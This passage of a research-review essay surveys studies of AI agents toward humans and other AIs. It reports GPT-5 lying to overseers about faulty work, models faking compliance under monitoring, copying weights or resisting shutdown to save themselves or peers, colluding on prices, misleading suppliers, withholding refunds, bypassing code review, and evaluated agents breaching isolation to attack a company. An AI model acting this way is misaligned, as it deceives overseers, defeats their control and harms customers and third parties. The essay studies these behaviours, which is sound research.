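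A false number is easier to recognise than a slanted account of a mistake, so this result depends less on the classifier's judgement. However, "automated review system" could mean anything from a capable AI to a form with a pass mark. GPT-5 may have responded as if it were filling in a form, which would make the result weaker evidence of how it treats other agents.

Midwittgenstein reused a template from earlier work on lying, which appears to be *Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception*. In that write-up, GPT-5 leads a group competing with another for money. Its true performance score is 71.3%, but it must report at least 90% to get the better budget. GPT-5 inflated the score in about 64% of runs when honesty would cost its group the entire $3 million budget, and in about 20% when lying would gain the group another $3 million. It never lied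 when the budget wasn't going to change, or when nothing suggested that its report would influence the decision.

Changing the stakes therefore raised GPT-5's deception rate from 0 to 64% with the same evaluator. That increase is larger than either gap between human and AI in the post-mortem, although the tasks differ. Both scenarios with Alex also threaten GPT-5 with a loss, the situation in which it had lied most. They don't show how it treats the two kinds of overseer when it could gain something or has nothing at stake. With nothing at stake, it might always be honest with both, and a test would then find perfect level agreement.

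GPT-5 also told different kinds of lies to the two overseers in the post-mortem. When it deceived humans, it left out the flag or wrote as if the faulty work had gone out automatically, without Alex's involvement. About half of its lies to AI overseers were similar. In the rest, it credited the review to unnamed humans, cited company policies that didn't exist, invented a "Sector Analysis" review, or falsely said that checks had stayed within their limits.

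Midwittgenstein sorted only about 20 deceptive transcripts per condition, using categories based on those same transcripts, and advises against relying on the count for each type of lie. The broader finding that about half of the sampled lies to AI overseers were fabrications, and none of those to humans were, is more convincing. Even so, with only about 20 lies to humans in the sample, the true share of fabrications among them could be as high as about 14%. If half of all GPT-5's lies to AI overseers were fabrications, they appeared in roughly 47% of its reports to AIs and in few or none of its reports to humans. The overall deception rates, 94% with AI overseers and 56% with humans, would then understate how differently it treated the two.

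But the different kinds of lies may also have distorted those rates, because a classifier can miss an omission more easily than an invented review. If Sonnet 4.6 missed some omissions in reports to humans, the true rate of lying to humans is above 56% and the gap is smaller than it looks. Midwittgenstein checked for classifier bias by hand, but doesn't give an error rate for either condition.

### One model and a fictional human

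All of these results come from GPT-5, in two scenarios where Alex can protect itself by lying. Midwittgenstein also tried Claude 4.0, but it deceived in 95 to 100% of runs in every condition, too often for any difference between conditions to show. Two newer models, Claude 4.7 and GPT-5.5, recognised the tests too often for their results to mean much. GPT-5 may also have recognised the tests, though less often, since Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that it showed awareness of being tested for alignment in 14% of samples.

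Nobody appears to have replicated the study. A replication would need to vary Alex's goal and job as well as the model, because Midwittgenstein kept the goal and job fixed and noted that such misbehaviour can depend heavily on the exact prompt.

As in other label swaps, the human overseer and human director exist only in the prompt, so the 56% rate is an estimate of how often GPT-5 deceives a character described as human. A real manager might ask a follow-up question, and GPT-5 might then confess or tell a bigger lie.

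Midwittgenstein ran the study out of concern that honesty training might not carry over to AI partners, because most safety training and testing involves a supposed human. The results fit that concern, but the study didn't examine training. GPT-5 might also have learned from ordinary text that deceiving a person is worse than giving a machine a false entry.

Some differences in how a model treats humans and AIs are desirable. Midwittgenstein would want an agent to be far more willing to shut down another agent than to kill a person. A difference in honesty is harder to justify, because people may rely on reports that an AI overseer has accepted.

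### Reading one rate off the other

Assuming the labels describe real use correctly, a firm that tested GPT-5 in this scenario with an AI overseer and then had human managers conduct the reviews would expect 6 honest reports in 100 and get 44. It might have rejected a model that suited it better than the test suggested. A firm that tested with a human overseer and then had an AI conduct the reviews would expect 44 honest reports and get 6.

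Recording whether the overseer was an AI isn't enough to prevent this. If two evaluators each ran a test between AIs, the one who happened to write a human director into the scenario would measure 58% deception, close to the rate with a human overseer, and the one who left the director out would measure 94%.

A correction based on GPT-5 wouldn't work well for other models either. If a model deceives AI overseers 20% of the time, subtracting GPT-5's 38-point gap would give an impossible rate of −18% with humans. Using odds avoids that problem, and GPT-5's odds ratio between AI and human overseers is (94/6) / (56/44), or about 12.3. Dividing the other model's odds by 12.3 gives a predicted rate of 2% with humans.

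Dividing a model's odds of deceiving AIs by 12.3 doesn't reliably predict how often it deceives humans. If Claude 4.0 deceived AIs in 95% of runs, the bottom of the reported range, its odds were 95/5 = 19. Dividing by 12.3 gives a predicted rate of about 61% with humans, but the actual rate was at least 95%.

The study also provides almost no evidence about rank agreement. Claude 4.0 deceived more than GPT-5 under both labels, but two models would keep the same order half the time by chance. Their rates with AI overseers were too close to distinguish reliably with 50 runs each, while their rates with human overseers were about 40 points apart. Someone choosing between them from the AI results alone would have missed this gap. A useful test of rank agreement would need more models and a scenario with less pressure, so that no model lies almost every time.

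### Misleading people to protect another model

GPT-5 was more honest when a human was behind the process, but that doesn't mean a human principal reliably keeps models honest. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Potter and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The models had routine jobs, such as grading another model's work or managing files on a server. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the shutdown of another model, which the researchers call the peer.

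The researchers told the models about their past dealings with the peer but never instructed them to protect it. All eight models sometimes protected it anyway. They gave misleading reports, interfered with the shutdown, pretended to comply when they expected monitoring, or copied the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to save it from deletion. The rates were higher for cooperative peers and reached 99% in some conditions, but models also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative.

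When a model inflates a peer's grade, it misleads the people who asked for the assessment. Together with Midwittgenstein's results, this suggests that models are not consistently more honest with humans than with AIs, or the reverse. GPT-5 was more honest with humans than with AIs, but other models, including a later version of GPT-5, misled humans to benefit an AI.

This does not show that the order reversed, which would take evidence that a model was more honest with AIs than with humans in the same task. Potter and colleagues studied whether models protect their peers, so their finding leaves open whether the models would have misled an AI supervisor just as often. When GPT-5 lied to a human overseer, it was also protecting an AI, because Alex was covering for itself.

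A model can protect a peer without deceiving anyone. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports for *Fortune* that Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, calling them unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. A supervisor would still have a model that won't do its job, but would know that it had refused. A peer-protection rate that included such refusals would be a poor measure of dishonesty, and Potter and colleagues recorded them separately.

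The researchers don't know why models protect peers. According to Kahn, the possible explanations they offer include role-play, patterns in the training data, safety training that taught too broad an idea of harm, and a real motive to preserve others. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the research group behind the study, says the term "peer-preservation" describes the behaviour and doesn't imply consciousness or genuine intent.

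Research from Google DeepMind raised doubts about earlier experiments in which models schemed to avoid shutdown. Kahn reports that the behaviour nearly disappeared when the prompts no longer stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer study, says her team's prompts contained no such language.

The original experiments did contain other possible cues. The record of past dealings included a trust score out of 10, which was 9.5 for a cooperative peer and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. A model could reasonably take this score as a hint that the relationship should matter. That would help explain why models protected trusted peers more, but not why they also protected uncooperative ones.

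A separate experiment suggests that the behaviour isn't universal. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave shutdown decisions to GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. The models fell into three groups, which Yang calls strategic override, normative refusal and full compliance. Mentioning a peer also raised the rate at which some models resisted their own shutdown, from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. The presence of another AI can therefore change how a model acts towards the people in charge of it, even when the decision isn't about the other AI.

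### An employee in place of the AI

When Kahn interviewed Song in April 2026, Song's team hadn't yet studied whether models would also scheme to save a human employee from being fired. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong later that year, tested this. It kept the history of the relationship the same but replaced the AI peer with a human colleague, who would lose their job if the model gave them a low score. Across four models, the rate of misbehaviour didn't differ significantly between the AI and human versions. In a separate check, the models' reports almost always described the colleague as a person, so the models hadn't missed the change.

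This makes loyalty among AIs a less likely explanation for the original result, at least in these models. A model that bends the rules to save a colleague's job may do the same for an AI because it treats the AI as another colleague. But with 50 runs per condition and rates near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 20 points either way, so the comparison could have missed a moderate preference for AIs or for people.

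The replication supports the direction of the original findings more than their size. It retested five of the original models and found that they protected trusted peers more in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 points of the published ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash in the same set-up, so the company may have changed the model. One reader of the replication asked for the raw transcripts and found the results very hard to interpret without them.

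Users can set how much a model reasons before acting. In the replication, more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more often, but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less often. The models' ranking could therefore change even when their partner stays the same, which makes it harder to test whether their ranking with AIs matches their ranking with people.

Training may also change the form of the behaviour without reducing it much. In OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose training stages are public, the combined rate of misbehaviour was 16.3 after the first stage tested and 15.1 in the finished model. Copying of weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, but pretending to comply under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who tracked only the copying would have missed that the model had become more deceptive towards the people monitoring it.

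Midwittgenstein varied who was deceived, while the replication varied who was protected. The results would be consistent if how often models lie depends on whether the party they deceive is human, but not on whether the party they protect is human. This explanation is speculative because the two studies used different models and tasks. A researcher could test it by having one model grade a colleague for a manager, with the colleague and the manager each labelled either human or AI. If the explanation is right, the model's rate of lying should change with the manager's label but differ little with the colleague's.

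## A model running a shop: rivals, suppliers and customers

In Midwittgenstein's scenarios, GPT-5 answered to one overseer. A model that runs a shop may deal with customers, suppliers, competitors and a manager, any of whom could be a person or another model. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, has put models in charge of small businesses in simulation and in real offices. In simulation, some of the models fixed prices, lied to suppliers and avoided paying refunds. The model that ran a real shop for Anthropic's staff sold metal cubes at a loss and gave snacks away.

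The simulated and real shops differed in many ways besides their customers, and mostly ran on different models, so comparing them doesn't show that models are ruthless with bots and soft with people.

### The simulated vending machine

In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a vending-machine business for one simulated year. It orders stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and pays daily fees. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial, and each model's score is its average over five runs. In a multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can message or trade with each other.

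No humans take part in either version. The suppliers and customers are characters in the simulation, and the Arena rivals are other language models. The rivals have human names, such as Owen Johnson, but the tool for complaining about them is called "report_agent", so a model has at least a hint that its rivals are AIs.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model had the best results yet on Vending-Bench 2. It also reported that Andon Labs had seen the model take worrying actions more often than earlier models had. Claude told one rival that it and Owen Johnson were charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and asked the rival to charge similar prices. According to the news site Futurism, it also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, denied this several simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at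 a large markup.

Claude World, a website that summarises Andon Labs' findings, reports that Opus 4.6 also misled a supplier. The model said it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you" when it was also buying from other suppliers, and the claim got it a 40% price cut.

Opus 4.6 promised a customer called Bonnie a refund of $3.50 and then didn't send it. In its reasoning, it considered telling her the payment had gone through, but rejected this as dishonest and likely to bring more emails. It thought of ignoring her, decided to pay after all, and then changed its mind again because "every dollar matters". Anthropic notes that every email or payment took a lot of simulated time, so the model was right to take that time into account. At the end of the year, according to Claude World, it listed "refund avoidance" among its successes and put the savings at hundreds of dollars.

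Later Claude models didn't move steadily in one direction. Andon Labs describes two of them in its own posts, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The details for Claude Opus 5 come from press reports by TechRepublic (*Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*) and the Japanese site TechFeed.

| Model | With rival models | With simulated suppliers | With simulated customers |
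|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Organised price agreements and misled rivals | Falsely claimed to buy from one supplier only | Promised refunds it didn't pay |
| Opus 4.8 | Joined price agreements and threatened price wars | No deception found | No deception found |
| Fable 5 | Started price agreements and planned to make a rival dependent on it | Invented a lower quote from a competitor | Reasoned that it could skip a payment |
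| Opus 5 | Broke 11 agreements | Invented better offers | Ignored complaints that called for refunds, but made no false promises |

Even inside the simulation, a model's conduct towards rivals did not reliably predict its conduct towards customers. Opus 4.8 knowingly joined a price agreement and raised its main drinks by about 34%, yet Andon Labs found no case of it deceiving anyone. Its honesty may partly reflect a lack of skill, since it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did well without fixing prices. It never accepted an invitation to do so in the Arena runs with Fable 5, and it finished ahead of Fable 5.

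In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Chance could explain this gap (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.10). Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Andon Labs reports that even after allowing for this, Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

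Price agreements also complicate the idea of treating someone well, because a model that keeps one is loyal to its rival while customers pay higher prices. Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week. According to TechFeed, Kimi K3 faced low prices from both of its competitors that week, which was bad for Kimi K3 but presumably good for customers. An evaluator who scored only honesty and cooperation between the agents would mark Opus 5 down for this, and might give full marks to a stable cartel.

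### Whether the models knew

Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Opus 4.6 "figured out it was in a simulation". The model's reasoning about Bonnie doesn't mention the simulation. It mentions the risk of bad reviews and more emails, as a shopkeeper with a real customer might.

That silence is poor evidence of what the model took Bonnie to be. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 on other simulated tasks, and the model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. Yet when the testers showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

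Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If models cheat simulated customers because they think the customers aren't real, Vending-Bench overstates how much they would cheat real people. But Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model is more likely to avoid misconduct that is easy to detect than misconduct that does serious harm.

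Opus 4.8 also seemed to weigh penalties. In one case it turned down collusion as "risky and probably against the rules", and in another it went ahead after noting that the rules didn't forbid it. Andon Labs contrasts this with older models, which often gave ethical reasons for behaving well. A model that is honest only when it expects a penalty could treat real customers differently depending on whether it thinks anyone is checking.

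Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, isn't reassured that models recognise the simulation. According to TechFeed, his view is that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has shown that models can tell a benchmark from a live business. A model that mistook a real customer for a simulated one might treat that customer as it treated Bonnie.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

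In 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office under the nickname Claudius. The customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to it on Slack. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also played the wholesaler.

Claudius was easy for customers to exploit. Anthropic reports that employees talked it into issuing many discount codes, which other customers then used to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who by one employee's estimate made up 99% of its customers. When that employee questioned the discount, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Its failures here were mostly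 about money, since it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions to make harmful substances.

Claudius was less accommodating with someone on the supply side. After it made up a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee called Sarah, a real employee corrected it. Claudius responded irritably and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". This could mean that the other party's role matters as much as whether they are human. But it was a single episode, during a period when Claudius also claimed it would deliver orders in person wearing a blue blazer.

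Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave it a manager, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same underlying model. The two agents discussed strategy in their own Slack channel, where Seymour gave stern orders. It banned prices with a margin under 50% and told Claudius to "execute with discipline".

Seymour was much more lenient with customers than its orders to Claudius would suggest. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, and giveaways halved. But when Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Seymour approved about 89% of the requests. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. On some nights, the two agents stopped discussing business and exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours,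 much as copies of Claude do when they have no task.

Anthropic thinks the shop may have begun to make money despite Seymour. It gives more credit to procedures that forced Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Better prompts also helped. Discounts may have fallen partly because employees had begun to tire of asking for them. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful caused many of the remaining problems, because they made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

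These customers were an unusual sample, since all of them worked for the company that made Claudius and many were testing it for fun. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines, but all were in the offices of AI companies and similar firms (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025).

Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports on a later experiment in which Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and put a Claude-based agent called Luna in charge, with $100,000 and two human employees. Luna scheduled too few staff for the busy weekend, then changed its decision after talking to the team. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article that relays a Bloomberg report, adds that Luna didn't always tell job candidates it was an AI, but admitted it immediately when one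 remarked that its camera was off. This omission is less serious than lying to a supplier, though a job applicant would probably want to know. Luna's power over its staff is limited because Andon Labs is their legal employer and people handle personnel matters.

### Did the simulation predict the shop?

Refunds allow the closest comparison because they were reported for both simulated and real customers. Opus 4.6 withheld refunds from simulated customers and counted this as a success, while Seymour tripled refunds to real ones. Taken at face value, the simulation predicted the opposite of what happened with real customers, but the settings also differed in several other ways.

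| | Vending-Bench 2 and Arena | Anthropic's office shop |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly Opus 4.6 and later for the hard dealing | Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 |
| Instructions | Do what it takes to maximise profits; only the final balance counts | Run the shop and avoid bankruptcy, with procedures and sales targets added later |
| Stakes | A benchmark score | Small sums of real money, with people ready to step in |
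| Pressure from customers | Complaints and requests for refunds | Months of requests for discounts and free items, many of them tests |
| Competitors | Rival models in the Arena | None reported |

The difference in models weakens the comparison most. Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Opus 5 bargained hard in the simulation, but none of them ran the office shop in the two phases that Anthropic describes. Newer models may simply bargain harder with everyone.

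Sonnet 4.5 is the only model here with reports from both settings. In the simulation it refused to collude, writing that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". In the office shop it was one of the models that Anthropic found too eager to please. Its conduct was therefore mild both in the simulation and towards people, but the match is weak, because refusing to join a cartel takes some firmness, which a model that grants every discount lacks.

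The prompt probably contributed to the hard dealing. Anthropic says the Vending-Bench wording is unusually direct in inviting a model to pursue profit alone, and warns developers to be careful with such language. But the wording can't fully explain the behaviour, because models in the same benchmark behaved very differently. In Andon Labs' tests, GPT-5.5 refunded all customers with faulty items, while Opus 4.7 refunded none of them.

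Pressure from customers might explain both results, even if models regard people and bots the same way. When Opus 4.6 reasoned about Bonnie, it repeatedly considered how much trouble she would cause and predicted that "she'll probably give up", whereas Anthropic's employees persisted for months. A model that gives in only to customers it expects to persist would be stingy in the simulation and generous in the office. No one has tested this explanation, but Andon Labs could test it by running Opus 4.6 in the office and by giving Sonnet 4.5 simulated customers who keep asking for discounts.

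Until then, the two shops show that a business could be badly wrong if it used either one to predict how a different model with different instructions would behave, but not that hard dealing in simulation fails to predict hard dealing with people.

### Agents that help each other around the rules

Seymour, another AI, granted most of what Claudius asked for. If Anthropic is right about the cause, a habit that models learned for users also shapes how they treat other agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, October 2026) looks at similar generosity between agents that share a workplace.

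Two agents, Alice and Bob, work in the same code repository. Each has its own task and owns some of the files, and they share no reward. If Alice's task requires a change to a file that Bob owns, she has to send the change to a reviewer, which approves only changes that don't harm anyone else. The reviewer then becomes unavailable. Bob can still edit his own files, so he can make Alice's change without review, and the study calls this a favour.

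Let *T*<sub>A</sub> be the set of files that Alice's task requires her to change, and *T*<sub>B</sub> the set that Bob's requires. Bob does Alice a favour if he makes an unreviewed change that meets her need and affects at least one file that is in *T*<sub>A</sub> but not in *T*<sub>B</sub>. Such a change breaks no access control, but it bypasses the review. Some tasks also contain a trap, where the obvious edit breaks a service belonging to a team that isn't present. A safe alternative always exists, but the agents don't know about the danger.

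Choudhury and colleagues tested four models in FavorBench, a set of small artificial repositories, and in a version of CooperBench, which uses feature requests from real open-source projects. The two agents in each run used the same model. The FavorBench figures below come from runs whose two warm-up tasks contained no traps.

| Model | Tasks with a favour, FavorBench | Favours that did harm, trap tasks only | Tasks with a favour, CooperBench |
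|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 70.2% | 49.7% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.4% | 70.3% | 46.5% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43.2% | 75.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 29.0% | 0.0% | 89.0% |

Claude did the fewest favours in FavorBench and the most in CooperBench. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is −0.8, but with four models, a value that low or lower would occur by chance one time in six. Favours were also easier in CooperBench, because the owner could approve a change that the other agent had already prepared. Still, the models' order changed even though every partner was an AI, as it did in the experiment with off-the-record responses.

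The researchers then changed the rules for GPT-6-Luna, which did favours on 86% of tasks in the comparison run. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer stopped them from asking each other directly, but favours fell only to 61% because owners saw the requests in a shared channel and acted on them. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required eliminated favours, and owners still completed all their own tasks.

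Much of the harm seems to have come from ignorance. On trap tasks, 43.9% of favours did harm when agents received no information about the absent team. That fell to 20.7% when an automatic check showed them which earlier edit had broken something. With the check, agents did favours on more tasks (87%, up from 77.5%) but more often chose a safe way to help.

### Is this helpfulness to users, extended to peers?

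Choudhury and colleagues say it is difficult to establish why the agents help. Training to serve users is a plausible explanation. A message in which Alice says she needs a change looks much like a request from a user, and a model that has learned to satisfy such requests may not check whether the sender is entitled to its help. FavorBench recorded no favours without a prior request from the other agent, which fits a habit of answering requests better than a general tendency to fix problems.

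The effect of a tight budget complicates this explanation. Owners normally had 15 turns to complete a task. With 8 turns, the rate of favours fell to 43%, and with 4 it fell to zero, although owners still passed 98% of their own tests. When the prompt told agents to help where possible, the rate at 4 turns rose to 87%, so they had been able to help. If the favours come from the same helpfulness that models show to users, it is a weaker version that they abandon when it competes with their assigned work. The favours may instead come from text about good colleagues, who also help when they have time.

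If helpfulness to users causes the rule-breaking, it does so by carrying over to other agents. A model would get around a safeguard because it treats an AI colleague much as it treats a person. A model that behaves consistently could still harm people, who would be outside the exchange but depend on the review that the agents skipped. Training such a model to be less obliging to other agents would also be risky, since this might make it less useful to people. The rule limiting each agent to its own task avoids that problem.

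Choudhury and colleagues had no human comparison condition, so their results can't show whether the behaviour is specific to AI peers. Repeating the experiment with Alice labelled as a human employee would help answer that. The peer-preservation replication found no significant preference for AI colleagues, but it tested saving a colleague's job, which is a much more dramatic favour than editing a settings file. To test whether training causes the behaviour, researchers would also have to compare versions of a model from before and after it learned to act as an assistant.

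Agents can also act together against outsiders because they share a goal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found in its August *Brief independent investigation* that hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had shared messages and joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. The incident is serious evidence about how agents coordinate when they find a way to communicate. It offers little evidence about how they would treat a person in conversation, because they were working on a technical target and had no user to advise, persuade or mislead.

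## Changing what a model believes about its users, then testing it on other agents

Most of the experiments described so far took a finished model and changed its partner or its task. Developers also need to know what happens when they change the model itself. If a developer retrains a model that is too suspicious of people, does its behaviour towards other AIs change as well, and by how much? Only a training experiment can answer that, and one from October 2026 comes close to doing so. An earlier theory had predicted some spillover.

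### Training as evidence about a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how they think about the training of AI assistants at Anthropic. In their view, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pre-training, because it has to keep track of what each character wants and knows to continue a story well. Post-training, which teaches the model to answer users, then refines one of these characters, the Assistant.

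Each training example then works as evidence about who the Assistant is. In one set of experiments that Marks and colleagues review, researchers trained models to slip security holes into code for users who hadn't asked for them. In unrelated conversations, the models later expressed a desire to harm humans. The training didn't have this broad effect when users explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing it on request isn't evidence of malice.

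In its formal version, *the persona selection model* treats training as an update to a set of hypotheses about the Assistant. For each possible character *c*:

new weight of *c* ∝ old weight of *c* × probability that *c* would give the trained reply

This matters when the audience changes, as an invented example can show. Suppose pre-training leaves a model with three possible Assistant characters. Each character replies honestly 90% of the time to audiences it is honest with, and 30% of the time to others. The developer trains the model only on honest replies to people.

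| Invented character | Weight before training | After one example | After ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 50% | 62.5% | 71.4% |
| Honest with people but not with AIs | 20% | 25% | 28.6% |
| Dishonest with everyone | 30% | 12.5% | almost 0% |

Ten examples almost eliminate the character who lies to everyone. But the other two behave identically with people, so their weights stay in the ratio of 5 to 2 however many such examples the developer adds. How honest the model is with AIs then depends on which of the two was more common in its pre-training data. Adding one honest reply to an AI would change the ratio, raising the first character's weight from 71% to 88%.

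The theory gives a reason to expect carry-over, but carry-over could fail if the second character keeps a lot of weight. Midwittgenstein worries about this case, in which honesty training with supposed humans might not extend to AI partners.

*The persona selection model* doesn't require the Assistant to be one coherent character in every context. Information in the prompt, such as "your partner is an AI", also shifts the weight given to each persona. The theory is therefore compatible with either the single-disposition account or the audience-persona account, which makes it hard to refute by changing the partner's label. It is more useful for predicting what training will do, because it focuses on what an example implies about the character rather than on who the partner was.

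The theory also covers written rules for a model's conduct. Marks and colleagues describe Anthropic's constitution for Claude as partly an attempt to create a new kind of AI character, which post-training then draws out. They think explicit examples matter most for traits that fictional characters seldom have, such as the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. If they are right, a developer who wants a model to treat other AIs in a particular way would be unwise to rely on the model's picture of a decent human being, because that picture is a poor guide to such cases.

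### An axis for staying in character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, represent the Assistant internally. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and again as itself. They averaged the activations for each role and for the model as itself. They then subtracted the average across roles from the model's own average and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A high position on it means the model is behaving as its usual self.

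When the researchers pushed a model away from the Assistant end, it more readily claimed a human name or a birthplace. When they pushed it further, it often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style.

They then tracked how models moved along the axis during conversations. The models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when a user talked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one.

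If that holds generally, a partner affects a model's persona mainly through what the partner writes. Copies of Claude that question each other about their experience send the kind of message that moved these models furthest, and the mystical style at the far end of the drift resembles the bliss conversations. This link is only plausible, because none of the three models tested was Claude. A person who sent the same messages should cause the same drift, which favours the setting account. But the drift measurements can't confirm this, because Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the human users. The models under test had no system prompt and had to judge their partner from its messages.

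Lu and colleagues also developed a way to stop the drift, called activation capping:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the activations at one layer of the model, *v* is the axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position on the axis, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If *τ* is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2 units in the Assistant's direction and the position becomes 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Capping several layers at once cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a bad persona, without lowering its scores on tests of ability.

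The axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, not how badly it behaves. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. A model could also stay close to the Assistant end and still treat one audience much worse than another.

### Reading about users

For *Social Priors*, three researchers at the University of Toronto fine-tuned (further trained) copies of Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, research papers, policy briefs and forum threads about people who use AI chatbots. They began with 1,625 scenarios drawn from public reports on how people use chatbots. Another model wrote four matched versions of each document that differed in the users' main motive.

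In one scenario, researchers ask an AI to survey a field. In the prosocial version, they want to make findings accessible to the public. In the antisocial version, they leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. The other versions describe users who pursue their own goals legitimately or who only want the task done. Each set contained 12,358 training documents, and the team trained three copies of Qwen on each set. "Antisocial" and "prosocial" describe the users in the documents, so an antisocial copy is one trained on documents about exploitative users.

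The antisocial copies agreed 98% of the time with claims that users mostly exploit others, compared with 7% for the original Qwen. When only 1% of the training text was antisocial, or about 130 documents, the copies still agreed 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone.

The antisocial copies also attributed negative intent to 78% of requests written with a harmless purpose, while every other model did so for at most 2%. For ambiguous requests, the figures were 99% and at most 23%. The researchers then showed the models five earlier requests by the same fictional user. The other fine-tuned copies were 26 to 29 percentage points more likely to be suspicious of an ambiguous request after an exploitative history than after a well-meaning one. The antisocial copies were equally suspicious after either history.

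In one case, a woman asked whether she would be wrong not to help her husband negotiate with a car dealership, since she felt she already did too much for him. The original model's output described her as trying to restore some balance, while an antisocial copy's output described her as using the negotiation "as a tool for emotional leverage".

The antisocial copies were less careful with dangerous requests than the original model. On a scale from 0 for refusal to 1 for direct help, they scored 0.27 on malicious requests, where the original scored 0.03, and 0.79 on harmless ones, slightly below the original's 0.87. A changed belief about users can't easily explain this, since one might expect a suspicious model to be more careful. The copies' own character seems to have changed as well. On a personality test, they chose Machiavellian answers 96% of the time, up from 22%, and a judge's rating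 of how well aligned their answers were fell from 84 to 23 out of 100.

Nobody wrote to these copies as a real user. All the evidence about "people" comes from fictional requesters and partners.

### What reached AI agents

The training documents described human users, so the copies' behaviour towards AI agents tests whether the effects of training carry over to them. The researchers adapted Xie and colleagues' $10 trust game, in which the amount sent triples, and also asked the model how much it expected to get back if it sent everything.

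| Other player, with no record of past play | Expected return, original | Expected return, antisocial | Amount sent, original | Amount sent, antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | $11.30 | $9.73 | $1.54 | $3.47 |
| A regular user of AI assistants | $10.60 | $7.04 | $0.42 | $3.01 |
| An AI agent | $14.48 | $8.83 | $1.04 | $5.29 |

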